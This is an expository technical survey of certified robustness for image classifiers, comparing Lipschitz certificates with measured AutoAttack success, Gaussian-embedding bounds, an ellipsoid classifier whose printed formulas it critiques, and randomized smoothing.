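On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack needs about twice the certified perturbation budget to reduce accuracy to the certified level. Certified accuracy is 69.9% at 36/255, and accuracy under AutoAttack is 69.7% at 72/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack is 62.6% at 108/255, and interpolating between the published budgets gives the same certified accuracy at about 54/255. The same comparison at a certified budget of 36/255 gives a ratio of about 2.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on Tiny-ImageNet.

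The gap between the certified limit and measured attack success would widen as the budget grows if every certified radius were too small by the same factor. An image adds to the gap when the budget exceeds its certified radius but is still too small for the attack to succeed. Few images meet this condition at a small budget, and more do at a larger one. The gap would shrink again only at budgets large enough for the attack to succeed on nearly every image.

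Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, found a widening gap in a different task. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and their certificate limits how many pixels an attacker can change at once. The Lipschitz constant restricts the combined movement of all the pixels' scores, so changing several pixels uses more of the budget than changing one. If R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ are the ℓ2 certified radii of n pixels, an attacker can change all of them only if

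R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ² ≤ ε².

Adding the squared radii in order, starting with the least robust pixel, gives the largest number of pixels that could change. Suppose three pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12. With ε = 0.1, at most two can change, because 0.06² + 0.08² already equals ε².

Massena and colleagues attacked 500 pet photographs with three attacks designed for segmentation and kept the worst result for each photograph. The gap between certified and measured pixel accuracy appeared to grow with ε. One reason they give is that the bound allows any combination of score changes whose total size is within the limit. A real change to the photograph affects many pixels' scores together, and fewer of these combinations are achievable as ε grows. They add that robustness at large ε requires a less accurate network, and that the attacks may have missed the worst perturbations.

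In an extreme case, a certificate can guarantee almost nothing even though the network resists many attacks. Chiron and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with several fixed Lipschitz constants. At L = 128, certifying an image at ε = 36/255 requires a margin of at least 25.6, which only 0.8% of the images have. The certificate therefore guarantees only that attack success is at most 99.1%. But 32.8% of all images survived AutoAttack at ε = 0.5, a perturbation limit 3.5 times as large. Under the same attack, only 0.3% survived on a ResNet-18 with no limit on its Lipschitz constant and no robust training.

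The comparison is inexact because the budgets differ, but an equally thorough attack at 36/255 could not cause more misclassifications than one at 0.5. The gap at 36/255 must therefore be at least about 32 percentage points. Certified accuracy can also exaggerate how much robustness a network loses when its Lipschitz constant rises. Raising L from 4 to 32 halved certified accuracy at 36/255, from 62.1% to 30.8%, but reduced accuracy after AutoAttack at ε = 0.5 only from 51.8% to 41.9%.

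### Why certificates and attacks disagree

The value used for L may be larger than the network's real constant. CPL XL's layers, for example, compute

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b).

When all the neurons in a CPL layer are active, the layer multiplies an input change along one of W's principal directions by 1 − 2s²/‖W‖², where s is the factor by which W stretches that change. This multiplier is 1 when s = 0 and −1 when s = ‖W‖, so the change keeps its full length in both cases. When s = ‖W‖/√2, the multiplier is 0 and the layer erases the change. A stack of such layers can therefore have a Lipschitz constant well below the certified value of 1. Hu and colleagues note that CPL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, which suggests that they shrink few directions this much.

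Even with the exact constant, the certificate understates the safe distance if the margin falls more slowly than L allows. For example, in a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes, a slope that averages 0.5 along the shortest path to the boundary makes the certified radius half the true distance. That alone would produce the factor of two seen for BRONet-M on CIFAR-10. Certificates that divide by √2 understate the distance further if an attacker cannot raise one score and lower another by equal amounts.

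An attack can also miss an adversarial example, as early attacks on defensive distillation did. Misleadingly flat gradients are less likely in networks with length-preserving layers, because these layers pass gradients back at nearly full size. However, AutoAttack searches only part of the space within the perturbation budget.

The certified accuracies also leave out Murray's allowance for rounding, which would raise the upper limits on attack success.

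### What complete verification could settle

A complete verifier could decide every undecided image. Brau and colleagues define a verifier as something that takes a classifier, an input and a budget, and either proves the prediction robust or returns "unknown". It is complete if it always produces an adversarial example when the prediction is not robust.

One method turns the network into a list of constraints for an optimization program. Take a ReLU neuron with input a and output z, and suppose that a can range from a negative number l to a positive number u within the budget. A variable t, which must be 0 or 1, represents whether the neuron is on:

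z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u·t, z ≤ a − l·(1 − t).

These constraints force z = a when t = 1 and z = 0 when t = 0, so they reproduce ReLU exactly. The program then either finds a perturbation of size at most ε that raises another class's score to at least the correct class's score, or proves that none exists.

For CPL XL, the verifier would need to check only the 690 undecided images. Suppose it proved 600 of them robust and found adversarial examples for the other 90. AutoAttack would have missed those 90 vulnerable images, and the true attack success rate would be (720 + 90) / 7,850 = 10.3%. Recalculating the certificates with the network's exact Lipschitz constant would show how many of the 600 robust images had failed certification only because the estimate of the constant was too large. The rest would have margins that fall more slowly than the exact constant allows.

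Brau and colleagues point out that a complete verifier could also find an image's exact safe distance by bisection. If an image is certified to 0.10 and an attack breaks it at 0.20, the verifier would test 0.15 next and continue with whichever half contains the boundary. Seven runs would locate the distance to within 0.001.

Complete verification is hard to compute because every neuron that might switch on or off needs its own variable t, and k such neurons have up to 2^k on-off patterns. The solver can often rule out many patterns at once, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is efficient in every case. Massena and colleagues note that even the leading verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. CPL XL has more than 200 times as many. Most recent verifiers solve an easier, approximate version of the problem,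 which can leave fewer images undecided but may not resolve them all.

For some networks, the certified limit on attack success is almost equal to the measured rate. BRONet's developers list published CIFAR-10 results for networks trained to have easily provable ℓ∞ robustness. One network uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its certified accuracy is 35.3% and its accuracy after attack is 35.4%. Its clean accuracy is 48.9%, so its true attack success rate is between 27.6% and 27.8%. However, it misclassifies about half of the images before any attack.

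### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network resist attacks without certifying it. It looks for weights that minimize

the average over training examples of max loss(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x is an image, y its label and δ the perturbation. During training, an attack such as PGD searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the network then learns from the perturbed image. Brau and colleagues stress that the attack only approximates the maximum. The loss that training reduces is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a low value does not guarantee robustness.

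Chiron and colleagues compared adversarial training with Lipschitz-constrained training on CIFAR-10. They used versions of ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, and ran AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. One method, LiST, adjusted the Lipschitz constant during training and used an offset in the loss to enlarge the margins.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after AutoAttack | Attack success, at least |
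|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 87.0% | 61.9% | 28.9% |
| Lipschitz, L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 24.8% |
| Lipschitz, LiST with offset | 76.9% | 53.0% | 31.1% |

The adversarially trained network classified more images correctly than either Lipschitz network, before and after the attack. The network with L = 1 has a lower measured attack success rate only because it misclassifies so many images before the attack. The 61.9% is a baseline for a small network, and larger adversarially trained networks have done better.

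The 61.9% has no published certificate, so the true attack success rate at this budget could be much higher than the minimum of 28.9% that AutoAttack establishes. For the LiST network with the offset, certificates cover 63.1% of the images at ε = 36/255, which limits any attack within that budget to a success rate of at most 18.0%. The adversarially trained network is a reasonable choice here for someone mainly worried about known attacks, but anyone who needs a limit on unknown attacks would need the certified network.

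The adversarially trained network may be hard to fool even though it lacks certificates. Brau and colleagues emphasize that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. Conversely, the exact safe distance of a linear classifier can be computed for every image, but all those distances may be tiny.

### Results in different norms

BRONet-L, a larger version of BRONet-M, has a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Its accuracy under an ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255 is lower, at 68.8%. This gap does not show that any certificates are false, because the ℓ∞ attack can make changes that the ℓ2 certificate does not cover. It would show that if both budgets were the same and in the same norm.

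Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount produces an ℓ2 change about 55.4 times that amount, so an ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to

(36/255) / 55.4 ≈ 0.65/255,

which is less than one step of an 8-bit image file. Within this ℓ2 budget, an attacker could change 1,296 of the numbers by one step each, since √1,296 = 36, or a single number by 36 steps, but could not change all 3,072 by even one step. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 can make an ℓ2 change of up to 111/255, about three times the certified distance. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, BRONet-L's accuracy falls to 21.0%. At that budget, at least 74.3% of attacks on correctly classified images succeed.

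Converting an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ certificate is valid but gives a loose bound on attack success. BRONet-L certifies 42.5% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 108/255, which covers ℓ∞ changes up to 1.95/255. Since its clean accuracy is 81.6%, this limits ℓ∞ attack success to 47.9%. AutoAttack's measured success rate was only 15.7%, even with a slightly larger budget of 2/255.

STAPS, a network trained specifically for ℓ∞ certification, has a certified accuracy of 62.7% at 2/255 and an accuracy of 65.9% after attack. Its clean accuracy is 79.8%, so its true attack success rate is between 17.4% and 21.4%. BRONet-L's accuracy after attack is slightly higher at this budget, but the STAPS result comes from earlier work, so the attacks may have differed in strength. The main difference is in certified accuracy, which is about 20 percentage points higher for STAPS.

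Converting a guarantee from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 also weakens it. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 2/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to 2/255, because an attacker could put the whole change into a single input coordinate.

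## Bounds that assume Gaussian embeddings

The certified limits described so far come from counting the test images whose margins are large enough. If the data follow Gaussian distributions, a formula with a few parameters can replace the count. Most of the bounds below make this assumption about an encoder's embeddings, not about pixels.

### The two-class formula

Suppose two classes are equally common, and an encoder maps their images to embeddings that follow N(μ, σ²I) for one class and N(−μ, σ²I) for the other. These are Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The classifier's boundary is the midplane, the set of points equally far from the two means. Let L be the encoder's Lipschitz constant for ℓ2 distances.

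1. Let s be an embedding's distance from the midplane, positive on the side of its own class and negative on the other. In both classes, s follows a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean ‖μ‖ and standard deviation σ.
2. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move the embedding by at most Lε, and so can lower s by at most Lε.
3. An error under attack therefore requires s ≤ Lε.

If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most t, this gives

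error under attack ≤ Φ((Lε − ‖μ‖)/σ).

Setting ε = 0 gives the clean error, Φ(−‖μ‖/σ), and the limit on the attack success rate follows from the two errors. With ‖μ‖ = 3σ, the results are:

| Lε | Error under attack, at most | Attack success rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0% |
| σ | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 2σ | 15.9% | 15.8% |
| 3σ | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| 5σ | 97.7% | 97.7% |

A fivefold change in L turns a strong guarantee into a vacuous one. Errors of that size are common because product bounds can overstate L by far more than a factor of five, and sampled slopes can understate it by as much.

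The bound is an equality only if the attacker can reach the midplane from almost every embedding within Lε of it, which the encoder may prevent. Suppose an encoder maps the input (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 5x₂), and the class means are at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) with σ = 1. The encoder's Lipschitz constant is 5 because it stretches the second coordinate, so for a budget of 1 the upper bound on the error under attack is 97.7%. But the classifier uses only the first coordinate, which the attacker can change by at most 1, so the true error under attack is 2.3%.

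A linear classifier applied directly to the inputs has no such gap, because the attacker can always move straight towards the boundary. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, derived an exact probability for this case. Their inputs follow a single Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. The classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum w·x, and another weighted sum determines the true label. They count only attacks that leave the true score unchanged, so the attacker can use only w⊥, the part of w perpendicular to the true weights. For ℓ2 attacks, the probability that such an attack exists is

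2Φ(ε‖w⊥‖ / √(wᵀΣw)) − 1.

If Σ = σ²I, ε = σ and the two weight vectors are 60 degrees apart, this probability is 61%. An attacker who is also allowed to change the true score can flip the prediction for 68% of inputs. Some of those changes may alter the correct answer, and the two-class embedding formula does not account for this.

### What each assumption contributes

Assuming a Gaussian distribution makes the limit much smaller than the mean and variance alone would allow. For any distribution of s with mean 3σ and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of s ≤ σ to 20%, while the Gaussian formula gives 2.3%. The formula can also give probabilities too small to measure by counting the test embeddings with s ≤ Lε, but it does this by extrapolating into the tail, where there is the least data to check the fit.

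Heavy tails can make that extrapolation badly wrong. If ‖μ‖ = 5σ and Lε = σ, the formula gives 0.003%. Now suppose the variance of s is 0.5σ² for 90% of images and 5.5σ² for the other 10%. The overall mean and variance are unchanged, but the probability that s ≤ σ rises to 0.44%, about 140 times the formula's value.

When the classes have unequal covariances, their error limits differ. With ‖μ‖ = 3σ and Lε = σ as before, giving one class a variance of 0.4σ² and the other 1.6σ² raises the average error limit only from 2.3% to 2.9%. However, the limit is 5.7% for the broader class and 0.08% for the narrower one. An attacker who can choose which images to attack would pick those from the broader class.

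The bound holds even if attacked embeddings aren't Gaussian, because it covers every move the attacker could choose up to a distance of Lε, including moves to places where clean embeddings almost never occur. An argument that treats attacked embeddings as further draws from the clean distribution doesn't cover all of these moves.

### Are learned embeddings Gaussian?

The formula requires each class to be Gaussian with the same covariance. Müller and Hein (2025) tested this in *Mahalanobis++*, using the features just before the final layer of ImageNet classifiers. They subtracted each class's mean from its features and compared the result with a Gaussian. The features of two strong networks, SwinV2-B and DeiT3, had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Those of ViT-augreg, a vision transformer trained with a carefully chosen mix of data augmentation and regularization, were close to Gaussian.

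The mean squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over directions, was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for ViT-augreg. The square roots of these values show that a typical class variance is off by about 50% in the first two networks and 22% in the third. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore differ in how well they fit the shared-variance assumption, so anyone using the formula has to test their particular encoder.

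Fitting a Gaussian to clean data can also give misleading results for unusual inputs. Müller and Hein studied detectors that reject an image if its features are far from every class's fitted Gaussian. These detectors often accept plain black or single-colour images, because such images tend to produce short feature vectors, which the detectors rate as normal.

Other work concerns the embeddings of all classes together. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (Betser, Gofer and colleagues, 2026) studies encoders trained with InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that pulls the embeddings of matching items together and pushes others apart. According to *Shared Gaussianization* (2026), low-dimensional projections of these embeddings become Gaussian as the dimension grows, under assumptions about alignment and concentration. On CIFAR-10, Betser and colleagues found that the coordinates were nearly Gaussian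 in a ResNet-18 trained contrastively but deviated substantially from Gaussian when the same architecture was trained with labels.

A Gaussian distribution for all the embeddings together is not evidence that each class has its own Gaussian distribution. If two class means each lie 3σ from the plane midway between them, the combined embeddings have two peaks along the line joining the means, which a single Gaussian cannot have.

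Embeddings can have nearly Gaussian coordinates without being jointly Gaussian. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, tested six image encoders, including four versions of CLIP, on 5,000 photographs. They first whitened the embeddings, rescaling them to variance 1 in every direction. If these high-dimensional embeddings were Gaussian, they would then all have nearly the same length. For one CLIP encoder with 768 dimensions, the standard deviation of the lengths was 5.99, compared with 1.02 for Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. Across the six encoders, the lengths varied 5.9 to 7.6 times as much as those of Gaussian samples.

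Ahnouch and Elaachak traced the excess to directions in which the original embeddings vary little. Whitening magnifies these directions, and an embedding's components along them tend to be large together for some images and small together for others. Each component can look almost Gaussian on its own while the embedding's total length varies far more than a Gaussian distribution would predict.

Earlier tests missed this because they examined one coordinate at a time in groups of 250 embeddings, which were too small to reveal small deviations. Ahnouch and Elaachak reproduced the procedure, and 98.7% of the image coordinates passed. When they tested all 5,000 embeddings as one group, only 26.4% passed, compared with 96.4% for a true Gaussian sample.

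They also proved that a contrastive loss computed from cosine similarity cannot determine the distribution of embedding lengths. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so multiplying each embedding by its own positive number leaves the loss unchanged. This result is compatible with Betser and colleagues' theorem, which covers a fixed number of coordinates, not the full vector.

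How much non-Gaussian embeddings affect a bound depends on how many directions it uses. The two-class formula uses only one, so a nearly Gaussian projection onto that direction may be accurate enough for moderate probabilities. A method that measures distance in all dimensions is much more sensitive to departures from a Gaussian. Among the whitened CLIP image embeddings, 31% exceeded a length that a Gaussian vector would exceed 1% of the time.

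Two other tests are less decisive. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) found that the statistical properties of CLIP embeddings change under rotation for ImageNet photographs but not for white-noise images. This rules out a single Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, but not a mixture of Gaussians with separate class means, which would also change under rotation. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) examined eight-dimensional image features and found that most of the data fit a Gaussian well, but outliers produced heavy tails. According to the paper, this fit is sufficient for its purpose, measuring the distance between distributions. It is weaker support for a bound on rare errors, which depends on the tails.

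### A classifier made of ellipsoids

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, built a classifier around the Gaussian assumption. They allow many classes, each with its own mean μᵢ, covariance Σᵢ and share πᵢ of the data. They first give a condition under which a robust classifier exists. Suppose an ellipsoid around each mean contains all but a share δ of its class, and every ellipsoid is then expanded by 2ε. If at most a share γ of each class lies in the expanded ellipsoids of other classes, some classifier has an error under attack of at most δ + γ. For Gaussians, chi-squared distributions bound both δ and γ.

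Their own classifier, ELLIPS, gives class i the score

−(z − μᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(z − μᵢ) − log det Σᵢ + 2 log πᵢ

for an embedding z, and picks the class with the highest score. The first term is minus the squared distance from the class mean, measured in units of the class's spread in each direction. The other terms favour compact and common classes. Statisticians know this rule as quadratic discriminant analysis.

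To find a safe distance, let m be the lead of the top class over the runner-up. Moving the embedding by a distance r changes the lead through a linear term and a quadratic term. Emmanouilidis and colleagues show that the remaining lead is at least

m − 2cr − kr².

Here c is the largest length, over all rivals i, of Σ⁻¹(z − μ) − Σᵢ⁻¹(z − μᵢ), where μ and Σ belong to the top class. The number k is positive if some rival's Gaussian is broader than the top class's in some direction, and zero otherwise. A broader rival loses score more slowly with distance, so the lead shrinks faster as the embedding moves away. Solving for the distance at which this lower limit reaches zero gives the radius

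r = m / (√(c² + km) + c).

For two classes with covariance σ²I and equal shares, k is zero and the radius equals the exact distance to the midplane, as in the basic formula. The result is geometric, so it holds for this classifier at any embedding, whether or not the data are Gaussian.

### Where L belongs in the radius

A guarantee for images also needs a value of L that is valid around the image. The radius for the image should then be r/L:

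m / (L·(√(c² + km) + c)).

In the paper's main theorem, L instead multiplies only the square root, which gives m / (L·√(c² + km) + c). The proof in the appendix multiplies the whole bracket by L, as the argument requires, but includes a stray eigenvalue factor.

The misplaced L makes the radius too large whenever L is above 1. Suppose L = 5, k = 0 and the embedding is at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The correct image radius is 1/5 = 0.20, but the printed formula gives 1/3 ≈ 0.33. If the encoder does stretch changes towards the boundary fivefold, an attacker can succeed at 0.20, which is inside the printed radius. The overestimate rises towards a factor of two as L grows. L is also a local constant, so the radius must stay within the neighbourhood where L is valid, but the theorem omits this condition.

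The printed formula in the paper's sample-size theorem is also wrong. The proof shows that estimating the means and covariances from n examples per class changes the radius by an amount of order (d/n)^(1/4), where d is the embedding's dimension. Ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the change near 0.1 with d = 128 would take on the order of d/0.1⁴, or 1.28 million, examples per class, but the printed formula gives about six. Six examples are too few to produce an invertible covariance matrix in 128 dimensions. The error does not affect the certificate, which applies to the classifier with whatever means and covariances it uses.

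### The penalty for an imperfect fit

Emmanouilidis and colleagues recognize that real embeddings only approximate a Gaussian mixture. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If P is the real distribution of embeddings and Q the fitted mixture, their theorem is

certified accuracy under P ≥ certified accuracy under Q − √(KL(P‖Q)/2).

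The proof compares the probability of the set of certified embeddings under P and Q. These two probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality.

| KL divergence | Penalty in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 |

At a KL divergence of 2, the theorem guarantees only that certified accuracy is at least zero, which is always true. High-dimensional embeddings reach this point easily, because KL divergences add up over independent dimensions. Misplacing the mean by 0.14 standard deviations in one dimension gives a divergence of 0.01. With that divergence in each of 768 dimensions, the total is 7.68 and the penalty is 196 percentage points. Emmanouilidis and colleagues use 128 dimensions, where the total would be 1.28 and the penalty 80 points.

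Pinsker's inequality is only part of the reason the bound is weak. If the error in each of the 768 dimensions is in the mean, the exact total variation distance is 95%, so some set of embeddings has almost no probability under one distribution and almost all of it under the other. The certified set may be very different from this one, but the bound must hold even if they are similar.

The theorem's condition, taken literally, never holds for digital images. There are finitely many 8-bit images of a given size, so their embeddings have a discrete distribution, whose KL divergence from any Gaussian mixture is infinite. The theorem can be informative only if pixel values are idealized as continuous.

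The proof also leaves out the labels. It uses the term "certified accuracy" for the probability of the certified set, but a certified embedding can still be misclassified. Suppose the embeddings form two perfect, well-separated Gaussians, but each contains equal numbers of cats and dogs. The KL divergence between the embedding distributions is zero and nearly every prediction is stable, yet accuracy is only 50%. Comparing the joint distributions of embeddings and labels would fix the proof.

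Someone with labelled test images doesn't need the penalty, because they can count the correctly classified images with large enough radii, as with any other certificate. The Gaussian fit is then useful only for producing a good classifier.

### The reported accuracies

For their experiments on photographs, Emmanouilidis and colleagues froze FARE-4, an adversarially fine-tuned version of CLIP's image encoder, and trained extra layers that produce 128-dimensional embeddings. The training loss separates the classes and encourages each to have equal variance in every direction. For ImageNet, it also penalizes the distance between each class and a Gaussian. The table compares the reported results with those of the best other method the paper lists at each budget. The last column divides by the reported clean accuracy of 90.1% on CIFAR-10. The paper gives no clean accuracy for the ImageNet comparison.

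| Test set | ℓ2 budget | Reported certified accuracy | Best other method | Implied limit on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% | 55.1% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 45.7% | 67.0% | – |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 31.1% | 42.2% | – |

The best ImageNet results come from DensePure, which uses a diffusion model and takes 36 minutes per image, compared with 2.7 minutes for the ellipsoid method. On CIFAR-10, the reported 78.2% at a budget of 0.5 is far above what 1-Lipschitz networks achieve, such as the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt, which certifies about 56% at a smaller budget of 0.42.

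These figures are not proven limits, because the encoder's local constant comes from CLEVER, which can underestimate it. If every estimate were half the real constant, every radius would be twice its correct size, and the accuracy reported for a budget of 1.0 would be the correct figure for 0.5. Certified accuracy at 0.5 would then fall from 78.2% to 40.5%, and the limit on attack success would rise from 13.2% to 55.1%. Using the formula with the misplaced L could cause an error up to this large.

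Attacks on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers could expose false certificates, but the paper reports attacks only on synthetic Gaussian data. On that data, the certified accuracy was close to the accuracy under a PGD attack. This result supports the geometry of the ellipsoid classifier but does not test the estimate of L, because the synthetic experiments have no encoder.

The paper reports no KL divergence for either dataset, so readers can't calculate the penalty from its results. Its evidence for the Gaussian fit is Mardia's test, which checks a distribution's asymmetry and the weight of its tails. Every class passed on both datasets. The paper also lists average scores of 0.027 and 0.014 without explaining their scale. If they are p-values, they count against a Gaussian fit at the usual 5% threshold.

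*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) argues that Mardia's test is poorly suited to high-dimensional image features, because with large samples it tends to reject even harmless deviations from normality. A 100% pass rate is therefore surprising. It could mean that the training loss worked very well or that the samples were too small to reveal deviations, as with the groups of 250 CLIP embeddings. In both cases, passing the test does not establish the upper bound on KL divergence that the theorem requires.

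### A Gaussian process in place of Gaussian data

*Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples* (Maeshima and Otsuka, 2024) uses "Gaussian" in another sense. Its classifier is a Gaussian process, which predicts a Gaussian distribution of scores for each input and draws one at random. The sign of that score determines the predicted class. The paper bounds the probability that the draw gives the wrong class for one attacked input, whereas an attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds.

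The bound makes no assumption about the data's distribution. It uses a kernel (a function that measures the similarity of two inputs) and only two training points: the original image and the most similar image of the other class. It uses these to calculate a predicted mean a and standard deviation b for the attacked input, and the probability of an error is below Φ(−a/b). The bound requires that the rest of the training data change the predicted mean by no more than a known tolerance, which the formula subtracts from a.

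Maeshima and Otsuka tested the bound on pairs of ImageNet classes, with 500 images per class. They moved each image an ℓ2 distance of 10 towards its nearest neighbour in the other class and set the tolerance to zero. The bound held for most images, but it tended to fail for images with a close neighbour in the other class. They explain that the real tolerance could be positive, so setting it to zero makes the result an approximation rather than a guarantee.

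The bound is also weak for typical images in these tests. The average distance to the nearest image of the other class was about 90. With this distance and the perturbation of 10, the formula gives limits between 33% and 50%, depending on the kernel settings. A perturbation of 10 moves the input so far from the training image, relative to the kernel's scale, that the prediction is close to chance.

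### Measuring sensitivity in the right direction

In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) replace both the Gaussian assumption and the single constant L. They study paraphrases that keep a text's meaning but change a classifier's output. The attacker's budget η limits how far the meaning can move, as measured by one embedding model. The classifier under attack applies a weighted sum to a second model's embeddings.

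For each text, they calculate how far a small paraphrase of unit size, as measured by the first model, can move the classifier's score. They divide the text's distance from the decision boundary by this sensitivity to get an adjusted margin. The attackable share of texts is then

P(adjusted margin < η).

Estimating this share requires only counting. With 1,000 independent texts, the whole estimated curve is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence, by a standard inequality for empirical distributions.

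The adjusted margin removes the looseness in the earlier example, where the encoder maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 5x₂). Only the first coordinate affects the answer, and the sensitivity along it is 1, not L = 5. At a budget of 1, the adjusted margin gives the true attackable share, 2.3%, while the formula with L gives 97.7%.

The calculation relies on the slope at the original text and on a continuous approximation to paraphrasing. The result limits real attacks only if the approximation stays accurate over the whole budget, so it is closer to an estimate than to a guarantee. However, it accounts for direction, which the Lipschitz constant L does not.

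### When the encoder has no useful constant

As L grows without limit, the error given by the two-class formula approaches 100%. In *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) asked whether attackers always succeed in that case. In their model, an attacker can move an embedding any distance, but only along a random line or within a random low-dimensional subspace.

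A classifier that must always answer is provably vulnerable, however well separated the classes are. For almost every example in at least one class, moving far enough in a random direction changes the answer with a probability of about one half or more. The proof uses a ball around the origin that is so large that starting from an ordinary embedding instead of the origin hardly matters. At least one class occupies no more than half of the ball's volume, so for an example in that class, a random point in the ball has roughly an even chance or better of belonging to another class.

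A classifier that can refuse to answer does much better. Balcan and colleagues give an embedding the label of its nearest training example, but only if that example is within a distance τ. Let r be the distance from the original embedding to the nearest training example of another class. To cause an error, the attacker's line must pass within τ of such an example. With m training examples and embeddings of dimension n, the probability of this is at most

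m·(τ/r)^(n−1).

With 50,000 training examples and τ equal to half of r, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻³⁴ in 128 dimensions. In 10 dimensions, the formula gives a value above 1, so it provides no guarantee. A smaller τ also makes the classifier reject more clean images, so the method works well only if the embeddings of clean images form tight clusters around the training examples.

The guarantee depends on the attacker's directions being random. Balcan and colleagues extend it to directions that are not completely random, but a real encoder might stretch small image changes mainly towards other classes. An attacker could then reach another class's training examples far more often than the formula allows.

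## Certificates from added Gaussian noise

Bounds that assume Gaussian embeddings can fail if the embeddings have a different distribution. Randomized smoothing avoids this risk because the defender adds the Gaussian noise and therefore knows its distribution exactly. The method assumes nothing about the images, their embeddings or the network.

### A vote over noisy copies

Smoothing starts with any classifier, called the base classifier. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, runs the base classifier on the result, and repeats this with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that would win the most votes over infinitely many noisy copies. Let p be the winning class's share of the votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

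σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a standard Gaussian variable is below 2.33 with probability 99%.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, often 100, and note the most common class.
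2. Classify n fresh copies, typically 10,000 to 100,000, and count the votes k for that class.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p, the value at which k or more votes would have probability α. The usual choice is α = 0.001, for 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula in place of p. Otherwise, give no certificate.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. If the defender has to estimate p from 9,900 votes out of 10,000, the lower bound on p is about 0.9865 and the radius is 0.55. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the radius is 0.57.

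This one-sided formula treats all the other classes as a single rival. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, also use a two-sided version, (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the runner-up's share. If the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the two-sided version certifies a radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.25, while the one-sided formula certifies none. But the defender then needs bounds that hold for several classes at once. The simplest way to get them is to divide α by the number of classes, which makes the bounds needlessly loose for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Delattre and colleagues instead use the first batch of copies to merge unlikely classes, which usually leaves three to five groups.

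### The vote as a Lipschitz score

The radius is a Lipschitz certificate, with Φ⁻¹(p) as the score. To see why, let p depend on the input x and consider how fast it can change:

1. By Stein's lemma, the slope of p in any direction is (1/σ)·E[s·F]. Here s is the noise in that direction, measured in units of σ, and F is 1 if the base classifier votes for the class and 0 if it doesn't.
2. For a given p, this average is largest when the votes for the class come from exactly the copies with the largest s, those with s above −Φ⁻¹(p). The average is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The slope of p is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.
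3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two slopes leaves at most 1/σ.

The score Φ⁻¹(p) is therefore 1/σ-Lipschitz, and it is zero when p is one half. Dividing the score by its Lipschitz constant, as in the two-class certificate, gives σΦ⁻¹(p).

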